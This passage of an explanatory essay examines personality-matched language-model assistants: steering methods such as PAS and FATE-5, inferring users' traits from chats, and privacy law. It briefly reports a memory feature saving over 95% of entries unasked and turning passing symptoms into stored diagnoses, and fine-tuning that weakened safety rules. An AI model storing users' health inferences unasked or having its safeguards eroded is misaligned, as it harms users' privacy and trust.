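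Zhu and colleagues write that PAS beat fine-tuning on all five traits, but its error on neuroticism was 0.98, higher than that of all four fine-tuned versions, which ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. In their breakdown by age, few-shot prompting also sometimes beats PAS on neuroticism, for instance among people aged 10 to 20 and 40 to 50. PAS may not be the best choice for someone like Ruth, whose anxiety is the most distinctive part of her profile.

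### From multiple choice to writing

An assistant writes replies, so it matters whether a method fitted to multiple-choice answers also changes what the model writes. Zhu and colleagues tested this with the passages described earlier, in which a model imagines a situation that fits a questionnaire statement. GPT-4o graded passages by models fitted to five of the test subjects. Three people also judged passages for three test subjects, without knowing which method had produced each one. The three judges then filled in the questionnaire and judged passages by models fitted to their own answers.

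The table gives the percentage of comparisons that PAS won, tied and lost, in that order. The human figures are rounded.

| PAS against | GPT-4o judging Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o judging Llama-3-70B | People judging for test subjects | People judging for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 31, 42, 27 | 32, 43, 25 | 41, 38, 21 | 40, 39, 21 |
| P² | 31, 40, 29 | 34, 37, 29 | 50, 25, 25 | 51, 25, 25 |
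| DPO | 33, 44, 23 | 35, 38, 27 | 75, 17, 7 | 74, 18, 9 |
| PPO | 34, 43, 23 | 37, 37, 26 | 69, 20, 11 | 68, 21, 11 |

PAS won more often than it lost in every comparison. The passages were of similar length, so the judges weren't simply rewarding longer ones. But its lead over few-shot prompting was small when GPT-4o was the judge. Excluding ties, PAS won 53% of those comparisons on the smaller model and 56% on the larger. The human judges preferred PAS more clearly, especially over DPO and PPO. However, a training mode in the rating software showed them GPT-4o's ratings for 30 example cases, so their judgments were not fully independent of it.

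There were also only three judges. Their judgements of passages fitted to their own answers are more interesting, because they didn't have to guess what someone else was like. Even in those judgements, PAS failed to beat few-shot prompting about 60% of the time.

The researchers also tested whether steering affects a model's reasoning. They steered Llama-3-8B toward very high or very low conscientiousness and gave it eight standard sets of problems. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy was 73.5% without steering, 74.2% with high conscientiousness and 72.8% with low. The gap between high and low is about 18 questions out of 1,319. The largest gap was on questions about dates, with 59.3% for high and 55.9% for low. The differences are small, but the model scored higher with high conscientiousness than with low on all eight sets. If the effect is real, an assistant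 matched to a careless user would make slightly more mistakes in that user's work.

### Reaching an exact level on five traits

Making a model more extraverted is easier than matching one person's levels of all five traits. In one check of such matching, Zhu and colleagues raised a subject's score on each trait by one point, fitted the methods again and measured the change in the model's own scores. The change was 2.70 for PAS and 2.47 for few-shot prompting. They count the larger change as better but don't say whether 2.70 is a total over the five traits or an average. It would be about half the intended change if it is a total, and nearly three times the intended change if it is an average.

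Most later work on steering has focused on strengthening or weakening traits. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, extract a vector for each end of each Big Five trait. To find the "outgoing" vector, for example, they have a model answer questions when instructed to be outgoing, and again when instructed to suppress the trait. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. Developers can then multiply it to change its strength, add it to other trait vectors, or subtract it.

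PAS was also retested with Llama-3-8B on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 questions about everyday situations for each trait. The score adds up how strongly a model expresses the high end of a trait when steered high and the low end when steered low. PAS averaged 6.93, the lowest of the seven methods. A prompt with a single adjective scored 8.39, P² scored 9.43, and the new vectors scored 9.60, almost the same as fine-tuning at 9.61. On PAPI, however, P² did far worse than PAS. The rankings can differ because the tests reward different things. A vivid portrait like P²'s is good for making a model strongly extraverted, but it exaggerates a person whose answers are mostly moderate.

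Feng and colleagues found that models don't move equally easily in every direction. They had another model rate how strongly the steered replies expressed each trait, from 0 to 100:

| Trait direction | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
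| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The model is already about as dependable as it can be without steering, and steering barely makes it self-interested, which the researchers attribute to its safety training. A disagreeable user would therefore get a poor match. The table also shows why intermediate levels are difficult to set. Nearly all of the increase in carelessness comes between 0 and 1, while more than half of the increase in nervousness comes between 1 and 2. A developer who wants a fairly nervous model would have to measure how that model's nervousness responds to steering.

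Traits also interfere with one another. Feng and colleagues found that the "nervous" and "careless" vectors point in partly similar directions, probably because texts often describe anxious people as distracted. Ruth is anxious but orderly. Making her assistant more nervous would also make it somewhat careless, so the developer would need to correct for that. The researchers report that these side effects are predictable, which would make a correction possible. Ruth's combination is common, and other profiles might need several corrections at once.

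A fixed vector also shifts a trait by the same amount in every reply, so an assistant sounds as nervous about a dinner recipe as about a missed flight. Feng and colleagues built a version that predicts, before each reply, how far to move each trait. A judge model chose its replies over those of the unsteered models in 73% to 91% of cases, depending on which model was steered. The models were playing fictional characters, such as a food-truck owner who should sound overwhelmed. Doing the same for a real user would require knowing how that person feels at the moment, which a questionnaire doesn't record.

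To capture degrees of a trait, Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used scores in place of opposite examples. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then recorded its activations when it answered other questions in character. For each trait and layer, they fitted the equation

s = w·a + b + ε

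where s is a trait score, a is the average activations for the characters with that score, w is the trait's direction, b is a constant and ε is the remaining error. The five directions overlapped little, so a separate adjustment for each trait looks feasible.

Frising and Balcells's steering worked in a narrow setting. When the model had to choose the five statements that best described it from a list of ten, the extraversion vector changed how many extraverted statements it chose. However, the number changed in jumps at uneven intervals, and large values of α produced gibberish. Frising and Balcells saw little effect in open-ended writing, although they read the outputs without scoring them. The vector had no effect when the prompt already described a character. This is a serious limitation for an assistant, whose prompt usually contains many instructions and earlier conversation. They applied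 their vectors only to the last token of the input, which may be one reason the effects were weak.

Prompting is often more effective than vectors or fine-tuning. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared the three methods on four models and found prompting the most effective overall. Its most detailed results are for emotions. A few-shot prompt asking for an intense emotion produced it in 87% of open-ended replies from Llama 3.1 8B, with a fluency of 4.6 out of 5. Adding a vector in two middle layers produced it in 75% of replies, with a fluency of 4.3. Adding a strong vector in every layer raised the rate to 92%, but fluency fell to 2.4.

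Prompts lacked fine control. Words such as "slightly" and "intensely" changed the strength of an emotion only partly, while a vector's effect rose steadily with its size. On extraversion, few-shot prompting produced a wide gap between introverted and extraverted models, but on a test with realistic situations, nearly every answer got the maximum rating. A vector applied to a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on that test and in an analysis of writing style. Fine control matters for a user like Ruth, who is fairly high on orderliness and doesn't want an assistant at the top of the scale.

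Banayeeanzade and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models did well on a personality questionnaire but much worse on tests of behaviour and writing style. A good score on PAPI's main test could be misleading in the same way. Changing one trait can also change a model in ways a user would not expect. Vectors for higher agreeableness made Llama 3.1 8B agree more often with stereotypes, and fine-tuning for neuroticism made it easier to bypass the model's safety rules.

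The most direct attempt to match an exact profile is *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, October 2026). It feeds five target scores, each from 0 to 100, to a small neural network. The network turns the scores into 64 vectors, which the language model processes as if they were the opening words of its prompt. Developers train the network once and can then enter any user's scores.

In the first of two training stages, the network learns from about 46,000 examples of dialogue labelled with personality scores, including Reddit comments by people who had taken personality tests. It also learns to make the model fill in two questionnaires as someone with the target scores would. This stage made the model's personality clear but its conversation less natural. In the second stage, the model writes several candidate replies, and another model scores each for naturalness and subtracts points for distance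 from the target profile. DPO then trains the model to prefer the best candidate over the worst.

Cho and colleagues tested the result with two questionnaires that they had kept out of the training. For 25 random profiles, they compared the five target scores *b* with the scores *b̂* that the model's answers produced:

error = √[ (1/5) Σₖ (*b̂*ₖ − *b*ₖ)² ]

A model that always scored 50 would have an error of about 28.9, because the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100.

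| Method | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-5 | 10.5 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
| Prompt with the target scores | 20.7 | 18.0 | 25.4 |
| Steering vectors | 28.8 | 28.6 | 26.8 |

The steering vectors, which follow Feng and colleagues' approach, did barely better here than ignoring the user. They did change the models' personality. When people judged which of two simulated speakers had more of a trait, they were right 78.5% of the time with steering vectors and 78.7% with FATE-5, where guessing would give 50%. But the vectors didn't bring the models to the requested level. People also rated the naturalness of the conversation at 20 out of 100 with steering vectors, compared with 68 for FATE-5 and 74 for the prompt with scores.

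FATE-5's advantage would probably be smaller with real users. Evenly spread targets include many extreme profiles, but most people score nearer the middle. If real scores had a standard deviation of 15, giving everyone an average personality would produce an error of only 15, not far above FATE-5's 9 to 12. The test also used three small models from 2024, and a prompt with exact scores may work better on a stronger model.

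FATE-5 is also designed to match trait scores rather than individual answers. Cho and colleagues create its training data by giving every questionnaire item for a trait the answer implied by the target score, reversing it where necessary. FATE-5 can therefore match a person's trait scores and still get many of their individual answers wrong. Few-shot prompting and PAS use the person's actual answers and could in principle do better, but Cho and colleagues did not include either in their comparison.

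## How much personal data matching needs, and what that data exposes

Fitting an assistant to one person with PAS takes little data by machine-learning standards. The user answers 120 items in 10 to 20 minutes, and the developer stores a small file of numbers for that user. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* puts the count at about 1,000, but the 24 heads that PAS selects in Llama-3-8B output 128 numbers each, for a total of 3,072. Either count takes up a few kilobytes, while a full copy of the model takes up about 16 gigabytes. Few-shot prompting needs no fitting, but the model has to process all 120 statements and ratings in every conversation, which is over a thousand tokens.

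The paper gives several figures for how long PAS takes compared with other methods. In the abstract, the researchers report that it takes one fifth as long as DPO. In the results, they report that it takes one sixth as long as PPO, and in the introduction they apply the one sixth to both. An appendix chart, based on 120 examples in batches of eight, shows smaller savings. DPO took 3.8 times as long as PAS and PPO took 4.9 times as long, so PAS needed about a quarter of DPO's time and a fifth of PPO's. Ordinary fine-tuning took 2.9 to 3.6 times as long as PAS. Because these are all ratios, a developer can't use them to work out what a million users would cost.

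### How short a questionnaire can be

Many users would probably rather not spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire before they can use an app. A shorter one gives less reliable scores. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance, and Cronbach's alpha is a common estimate of it. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with length:

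ρ* = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the reliability of the original scale, ρ* is the reliability of the new one, and *k* is the new length divided by the old. The 24-item neuroticism scale has a reliability of 0.90. Cutting it to two items makes *k* = 1/12, so ρ* = 0.075 / 0.175, or about 0.43.

| Neuroticism items | Items for all five traits | Time | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 120 | 10–20 minutes | 0.90 |
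| 12 | 60 | 5–10 minutes | 0.82 |
| 8 | 40 | 3–7 minutes | 0.75 |
| 4 | 20 | 2–3 minutes | 0.60 |
| 2 | 10 | 1–2 minutes | 0.43 |

Halving the full questionnaire lowers reliability by only 0.08, but going from four items to two lowers it by 0.17. Scales that start out less reliable end up worse; for example, one that starts at 0.81 falls to 0.26 with two items.

Suppose Ruth's true neuroticism is one standard deviation above average. If chance errors follow a bell curve, the 24-item scale would place her below average about once in 700 attempts, and the two-item scale about once in five. An assistant adjusted to the two-item scale would treat about one in five people like her as calmer than average. The two-item scale also weakens correlations with other measures. If the full neuroticism score correlated at 0.30 with wanting reassurance, the two-item score would correlate at only about 0.21.

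Real short forms can beat these figures because the formula wrongly assumes that all items are alike. A test designer can keep the items that correlate most strongly with the full score, drop the ones that confuse people, and spread the rest over different facets. For example, "Worry about things" and "Go on binges" both count toward neuroticism. People's answers to them may correlate only weakly, which lowers alpha, but the pair covers more of the trait than two items about worrying would. Alpha is also a harsh measure of a short form, since even two items picked at random from 24 interchangeable ones would correlate at about 0.69 with the full score, and a good pair should do better.

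Choosing very similar items raises alpha but narrows what a scale measures. Johnson's four-item facet scales have an average alpha of 0.75, well above the 0.60 in the table, because the items within a facet resemble one another. Four items about vulnerability measure it fairly reliably, but they give a developer little idea of how easily Ruth gets angry.

All this concerns trait scores, not the match itself. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* does not test how quickly the match gets worse with fewer answers. It varies the number of attention heads but always uses the full set of answers. Its two questionnaires do allow a rough comparison. With few-shot prompting, GPT-4o was given 24 answers per Big Five trait and only six per Dark Triad trait, yet its errors were no larger on the Dark Triad. A capable model may therefore need far fewer than 120 answers, though the questionnaires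 differ in too many other ways to settle this.

PAS would probably degrade more, because useless probes pass its accuracy check by luck more often when there are fewer examples. Ten answers would leave about eight examples for checking, and some 36 useless probes could get at least seven of them right, more than enough to fill the 24 places. This would be easy to test by refitting each method with 10, 20, 40 and 80 of the test subjects' answers and seeing where the Aligned Score stops improving.

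### Inferring traits from conversation

A developer could estimate a user's traits from what they type instead of using a questionnaire, but the accuracy depends heavily on what the conversation is about. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had people talk to a chatbot and compared its estimates with their questionnaire scores. The average correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot steered the conversation toward personality, 0.22 in a more natural conversation, and about 0.12 when the chatbot behaved like an ordinary helpful assistant.

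Later studies found a similar spread. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had 33 people each hold 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, built around questions such as how they had handled a recent mistake. A second model estimated each person's traits from all 20 transcripts. The participants then filled in a 50-item inventory. The correlations between the model's estimates and the inventory scores were 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness.

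With only 33 people, these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for agreeableness runs from about 0.04 to 0.64. Matšenas and colleagues also call the two methods equivalent for three traits because the average scores did not differ significantly. But a small sample can easily miss a difference, and similar averages don't show that the methods agree about individuals. It is also unclear whether the conversations saved anyone effort, since each could take up to ten messages from the user, or 200 in all.

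The participants rated both sets of results about equally accurate, at around 4 out of 5. These ratings are encouraging for a product but weak evidence of accuracy, because people often accept plausible descriptions of themselves and may not object to a wrong profile.

Models infer personality much less accurately from conversations that weren't designed to reveal it. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. (This is Jianfeng Zhu, not the Minjun Zhu who led the PAPI work.) Three models used the transcripts to estimate the speakers' answers to the BFI-10, a Big Five inventory with two items per trait. The highest correlation with the speakers' actual answers was 0.27 for a single item, "tends to be lazy", and 0.25 for a trait, conscientiousness.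 No other trait exceeded 0.15, and one model's estimates of extraversion and neuroticism had slightly negative correlations.

A model gave nearly the same scores when the researchers repeated the test, so a developer who checked only for consistency would conclude that the method worked. More text helped up to a point. Most correlations were below 0.06 with 100 tokens of transcript, and the best reached about 0.22 with 1,000 tokens, but the full transcript gave no further gain. In *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (2025), the same three researchers found that GPT-4o did better when it first predicted the individual questionnaire answers and then worked out the traits from them.

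Part of the poor result comes from the questionnaire. If a two-item scale has a reliability of 0.43, even a perfect estimate of someone's trait would correlate with their score at only √0.43, or about 0.65. Correcting for this would raise a correlation of 0.25 to about 0.38. The three models also had no training for the task, and today's best models are much stronger.

The most relevant evidence for an assistant's developer comes from real chat histories. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people, about 93 each. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three levels of each trait. The model beat random guessing in some cases, with the largest gain for extraversion in conversations about relationships and personal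 reflection, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline. If the baseline was one in three, the model was correct about 48% of the time.

Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports a top accuracy of 61% for the same study. The model predicted agreeableness and emotional stability well and conscientiousness poorly, and it improved with longer chat histories. The 61% is hard to compare with the correlations from the other studies. If the three trait levels were equally common, a correlation of 0.4 would put about 45% of people in the right one, and 61% would require a correlation above 0.7. But the levels were probably unequal. The gain over the baseline is therefore more informative than the accuracy itself, since always guessing the most common level would already score well.

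All these studies compare a model's estimates with what people reported about themselves. The University of Michigan article *Say what's on your mind*, which covers a similar study of open-ended speech and writing, lists the lack of any comparison with the judgments of friends or family among the study's limits. Some of the disagreement between estimates and self-reports may come from people misjudging themselves. This doesn't matter if the goal is to reproduce a person's questionnaire answers.

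Inference is thus the less accurate method for now, and it uses far more personal data than 120 ratings do. It also gets easier the longer someone uses an assistant. Karnam et al. (2026) studied 825,000 ChatGPT interactions donated by 300 people, who had obtained their records through European data rights. Over time, these people disclosed personal information more often and about more subjects.

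### How identifiable a profile is

A set of 120 answers can single a person out, even without a name. Five options per item allow 5¹²⁰, or about 10⁸⁴, different sets. People's answers are far from random, so the realistic variety is much smaller, but a few answers still rule out most people. If every item divided people the way "Love to help others" did in the invented example, with 40% choosing each of the two highest ratings, two strangers would agree on an item about 34% of the time. If the items were also unrelated, knowing 12 of someone's answers would leave, on average, fewer than one other match among PAPI's 307,313 Big Five respondents. Real items are related, so the number needed would be higher, though still well short of 120.

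To name the person, someone would need that person's answers to the same items from another source. This is plausible, because the IPIP items are free to use and a dating site or employer could give the same test. If Ruth retook the test and changed her answer by one step on half the items, her two sets of answers would differ by an average of 0.5 steps per item, while two strangers' answers would differ by about 1.0 on items like the one above. Over 120 items, that difference would probably be enough to link Ruth's two sets.

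Trait scores reveal much less. If a developer keeps only whether Ruth is low, medium or high on each of five traits, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible profiles, or an average of about 1,265 PAPI respondents per profile. But some profiles are much rarer than others. If "medium" means within one standard deviation of the mean and the traits are independent, about 45,600 respondents would be medium on all five traits, while only about 31 would share any given profile with only low or high scores. PAPI also records gender and country. If one of those 31 respondents is a British man, the expected number of other British men among them is below one.

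Developers can therefore trade accuracy for privacy. Methods that work from trait scores, such as Personalized Soups and FATE-5, could use rounded scores. PAS and few-shot prompting need the individual answers, which include how Ruth votes, whether she often feels blue and whether she goes on binges.

Conversations expose more than either, because a model can work out facts that the user never stated. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 demographic, economic and clinical attributes from a single conversation. Nobody had tricked the user into revealing anything. A typical conversation gives away less, but a regular user has hundreds of conversations.

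Assistants also condense conversations into stored notes. The title of *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) refers to the picture of a user that ChatGPT's memory feature builds up. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information. ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of the memory entries without being asked.

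Zaman and Hoque also found that the memory feature turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses. This again confuses states with traits, and it also harms privacy. If Ruth mentions sleeping badly before a flight, a note that she has insomnia is both wrong and more sensitive than what she wrote. A questionnaire at least asks about her usual behaviour, and she knows she is filling it in.

### Whether a steering vector is personal data

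A developer who uses PAS could delete Ruth's answers after fitting and keep only the vectors. The PAPI researchers write that the stored numbers represent directions toward a person's preferences "rather than memorizing specific preferences", but this describes how the method works and doesn't guarantee privacy. The small size of the file doesn't protect her either, because the 120 answers contain at most 279 bits of information, and 1,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 16,000 bits.

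Someone who obtained the file could load it into the same model and give the model the questionnaire. The answers would be poor copies of Ruth's, since PAS misses by about 0.9 points per item on the Big Five, and guessing from how people generally answer might be as accurate. An attacker who already had a list of people's answers could do better by running PAS on each set and looking for vectors that matched Ruth's. This would take one run per candidate, and PAS is fast. It would work best if the attacker knew how the developer had divided the examples between training and checking. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* includes no experiment on either attack.

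As long as the vectors are stored under Ruth's account, no attack is needed to link them to her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. The court asked whether the information was linked to a person by its content, purpose or effect. Ruth's vectors seem to be linked to her in all three ways, since the company derives them from her answers, keeps them under her account and uses them to make a model respond like her.

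A file without her name is harder to classify. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, but it does cover pseudonymised data, where a code replaces the name and someone can still link the two. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. A cloud company that runs the model and sees only coded vectors might therefore fall outside the GDPR, while the assistant's developer would still be covered because it has the account list. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

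### How the law treats trait profiles

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences, behaviour, reliability or health. Scoring Ruth's questionnaire and guessing her traits from her chats both fit this definition. Profiling is legal if the company has a lawful basis, such as her consent, and tells her what it is doing. She can ask for a copy of the data, including scores the company inferred, and in many circumstances she can have it deleted.

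The law also requires companies to collect no more data than they need for their purpose, so the missing experiment on questionnaire length matters legally too. If 20 answers gave nearly as good a match as 120, a company would have trouble justifying the other 100.

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include political opinions, religious beliefs and health but not personality. Ruth's answer about voting for liberal candidates therefore falls into a special category, even though the trait it measures, openness, does not. A company would normally need her explicit consent to use that answer. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the Court of Justice held that the special categories also cover data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a high neuroticism score might count as health data if a company used it to flag possible depression,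 though this is less clear for a score that only changes an assistant's tone.

A separate rule restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It would apply to automatically refusing Ruth a loan because of her trait profile, but would rarely apply to giving her replies in a calmer tone.

The PAPI researchers write that they comply with the GDPR, but some details raise questions about this. They mention permission from the IPIP's administrators, which is different from the respondents' agreement to have their answers used for fitting AI models. The youngest respondents were 10, and under the GDPR children can't consent to online services by themselves until they are 16, or as young as 13 if a country chooses. The respondents almost certainly took the test before the law applied, since Johnson already had the data in 2014. The GDPR also makes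 allowances for scientific research. None of this shows that the researchers broke the law, but a company couldn't assume that using the dataset in a commercial product would comply.

In the United States, most of the relevant rules are state laws. California's law is the most explicit about personality. The California Consumer Privacy Act treats inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, "psychological trends" or predispositions. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see such inferences even if the business generated them internally. An amendment in force since January 2025 adds that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. That wording could well cover a steering vector that makes a model give Ruth's answers. The act applies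 only to businesses that exceed a certain size or handle a large amount of personal data.

California's list of sensitive information includes health and religious beliefs but not political opinions, so Ruth's answer about voting gets less protection there than in Europe. California regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 require risk assessments for certain uses of personal data. From January 2027, they also give people rights over automated technology that businesses use for significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. Those rights would apply if an employer used the same profile to choose whom to hire, but not if an assistant used it to adjust its manner.

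General privacy laws also took effect in Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island at the start of 2026. Like most such state laws, they let people opt out of profiling used for decisions with major consequences. A company that adjusts only how its assistant talks would face few limits under these laws beyond the general duties of notice and security.

### Safeguards

The PAPI paper's ethics statement proposes three privacy measures: separating personality profiles from identifying information, encrypting the profiles, and letting users control which aspects of their personality the system uses. The paper doesn't implement or test these measures in an assistant.

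Storing profiles separately from names protects users only partly, because the assistant must know whose profile to load. A company can keep the two in different databases so that a thief who gets one doesn't get the other, but the company can always join them. In PAPI, the researchers replaced respondents' names with numbers, but a person's answers can still identify them. The researchers write that only authorised researchers can access the dataset, but the abstract announces its public release, and the Big Five answers were already in a public archive.

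Desmarais reports that the ETH Zurich researchers hope to automate the removal of identifying details from chats. This would help against careless disclosure, but it wouldn't hide personality, which shows in what people ask about and how they write. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tests for a similar weakness by trying to infer users' age, gender and country from ChatGPT histories after explicit mentions are removed.

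Encryption protects stored profiles from thieves and data in transit from eavesdroppers. It does not prevent the company from misusing a profile, because the company has to decrypt the profile to use it. The main fear about trait profiles is that someone will use them to manipulate people, and the company is well placed to do so.

The researchers also suggest monitoring users' interactions and weakening the match when it seems to reinforce harmful behaviour. This would require watching conversations continuously, so it would collect far more personal data than the questionnaire it is meant to make safer.

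Keeping the profile on the user's own device is a stronger safeguard, though the PAPI researchers don't propose it. The vectors would fit easily on any phone. But if the model runs on a company's servers, the phone has to send the vectors or answers there for each conversation, and the company could keep them. Full protection requires running the model on the device too. With its weights compressed to four bits each, Llama-3-8B takes about four gigabytes, so a good laptop can run it. Ruth's profile and conversations would both stay private, but her assistant would be much weaker than the best ones available online.

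A compromise is to score the questionnaire on the phone and send only the five rounded trait levels. The company would then learn which of 243 profiles Ruth has, but not how she votes. It would still see her conversations and could estimate her traits from those. Local storage helps most when the company also promises not to infer what the user has withheld.

How much control users have over which traits the assistant uses depends on the method. With separate trait scores, Ruth could let the assistant use her conscientiousness score but not her neuroticism score. This is harder with PAS because one set of vectors reflects all her answers, so the developer would have to drop the neuroticism items and refit the vectors. Leaving out a trait doesn't hide it completely, because traits correlate and it can be partly inferred from the remaining answers.

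Control is only useful if people can see what the system has inferred about them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) studies this by running a program over people's ChatGPT histories and asking for their reactions to its inferences. The program sorts these into six categories, including relationships, goals, and a category for personality, values and thinking styles. A settings page that showed such inferences could let Ruth correct a memory that calls her an insomniac, or delete her neuroticism score and ask directly for a calm tone. Asking for the tone would give the company one preference instead of 120 questionnaire answers.

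## Predicting what a user wants from their traits

Ruth can ask for a calm tone only if she has thought about tone. An assistant also gets many questions it has never discussed with her, such as which hotel to book or which festival tickets to buy. If personality shapes preferences consistently, an assistant that knew her traits could predict what she would choose.

### The PACIFIC experiments

In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on language models. They start from how people get to know their friends. If a friend likes new experiences but finds parties draining and avoids small talk, you wouldn't suggest a rooftop mixer, even if the friend once mentioned one.

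Their experiments begin with PREFEVAL, a benchmark another team published in 2025. It contains 1,000 synthetic user preferences, each with a question and four possible answers, only one of which fits the preference. Zhao and colleagues made the task harder by withholding the relevant preference, so the model has to infer the answer from preferences about other subjects.

They also had a language model rate every preference and answer option from 1 to 7 on each Big Five trait. A score above 4 counts as high and a score below 4 as low, which gives ten trait directions, such as high openness or low agreeableness. They then compared four conditions, giving the model no preferences, five preferences with mixed traits, five that shared the trait direction of the right answer ("aligned"), or five aligned preferences plus two mismatched ones ("contaminated").

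Few preferences in PREFEVAL express some directions, such as high extraversion, and its published results cover only six of the ten directions. So the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a new dataset of 1,200 preferences and questions, 120 for each direction. In one example, a user asks how to get tickets for a music festival. The options are a pass for the pit in front of the stage, a reserved grandstand seat, a cheap seat in the uncrowded upper levels, and a private lounge. The user's hidden preference is to stand close to the action, so the right answer is the pit. In the aligned condition, the model might learn that this user likes team sports and busy markets, and it would have to infer the hidden preference from that.

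The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right. The last four columns are for the new dataset.

| Preferences shown | PREFEVAL | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 25.75 | 33.75 | 38.0 | 50.5 |
| Mixed | 67.5 | 29.25 | 29.5 | 61.5 | 63.5 |
| Aligned | 82.5 | 63.0 | 88.75 | 99.25 | 97.5 |
| Contaminated | 72.92 | 61.75 | | 98.0 | 95.0 |

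(The table omits Llama's contaminated result because the paper prints the same ten trait-by-trait figures for it as for Gemma, which is probably a copying error.)

Aligned preferences gave the best results in every case, but on PREFEVAL most of the gain came from showing the model any preferences at all. Zhao and colleagues call the improvement from mixed preferences slight, but it is 21 points, and aligning the traits added only 15 more. Traits mattered much more on the new dataset, where mixed preferences hardly helped the small Gemma model and aligned ones more than doubled its accuracy.

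A real user's history isn't sorted by trait, so an assistant would have to find the relevant preferences itself. A standard retriever converts the question and each stored preference into vectors and picks the preferences closest to the question, which tend to be about the same topic. With this retriever, Gemma scored 30.25% on the new dataset, about the same as with mixed preferences. Training the retriever to place questions and preferences with the same trait direction close together raised accuracy to 43%, still 20 points below the aligned condition.

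The retriever needs trait labels only for training, but a trait is an odd label for a question. The festival question is labeled extraverted only because Gemini wrote it to go with an extravert's preference. An introvert could ask the same question, and an assistant that responded by looking for signs of extraversion would get the wrong idea of that user. The problem would be smaller with a real history, since an introvert's history presumably contains few such signs.

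### Mirroring a trait or compensating for it

Zhao and colleagues base the trait labels on two rules for predicting preferences from personality. For openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, they use mirroring, which they take from self-congruity theory in consumer research. The theory holds that people prefer products and activities that fit how they see themselves, so an organised person should want a structured tool and a curious person something new.

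For neuroticism, the researchers assume that people want options that compensate for the trait. Mirroring it would make no sense, because anxious people don't seek stress. An option gets a high neuroticism score if it offers guarantees, predictability or comfort, and a low one if it offers speed, high stakes or blunt truths.

They illustrate this with a traveller choosing between a 45-minute layover and a three-hour one. The longer layover belongs at the high end of the scale because it protects against a missed connection, while the shorter one belongs at the low end because it saves two and a quarter hours at some risk. Ruth scores high on neuroticism, so the rule predicts that she will choose the longer layover. It predicts that a calm neighbour will choose the shorter one, and the neighbour might find the offer of extra time patronising.

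Compensating here applies to what the assistant recommends, not how it talks. Ruth would probably pick the long layover herself, so a model that copied her choices would book the same flights as one that followed the compensating rule. The first might express worry about the connection and the second might reassure her, but PACIFIC tests only the booking.

The layover a person prefers also depends on things other than neuroticism. The calm neighbour would want three hours too if the next flight left a day later, or if he was on his way to a wedding. Traits can also imply conflicting preferences. The festival pit scores 7 for extraversion and 1 for neuroticism, because it is sociable but uncomfortable and a little risky. An anxious extravert should want it under the mirroring rule but avoid it under the compensating rule. The rules don't specify which trait should take priority.

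People may also want to compensate for other traits. The mirroring rule labels structured options as suited to organised people, though disorganised people may want them just as much. The dataset can't show whether people prefer options that match their traits or compensate for them, because its labels assume the rule.

### What the accuracy figures measure

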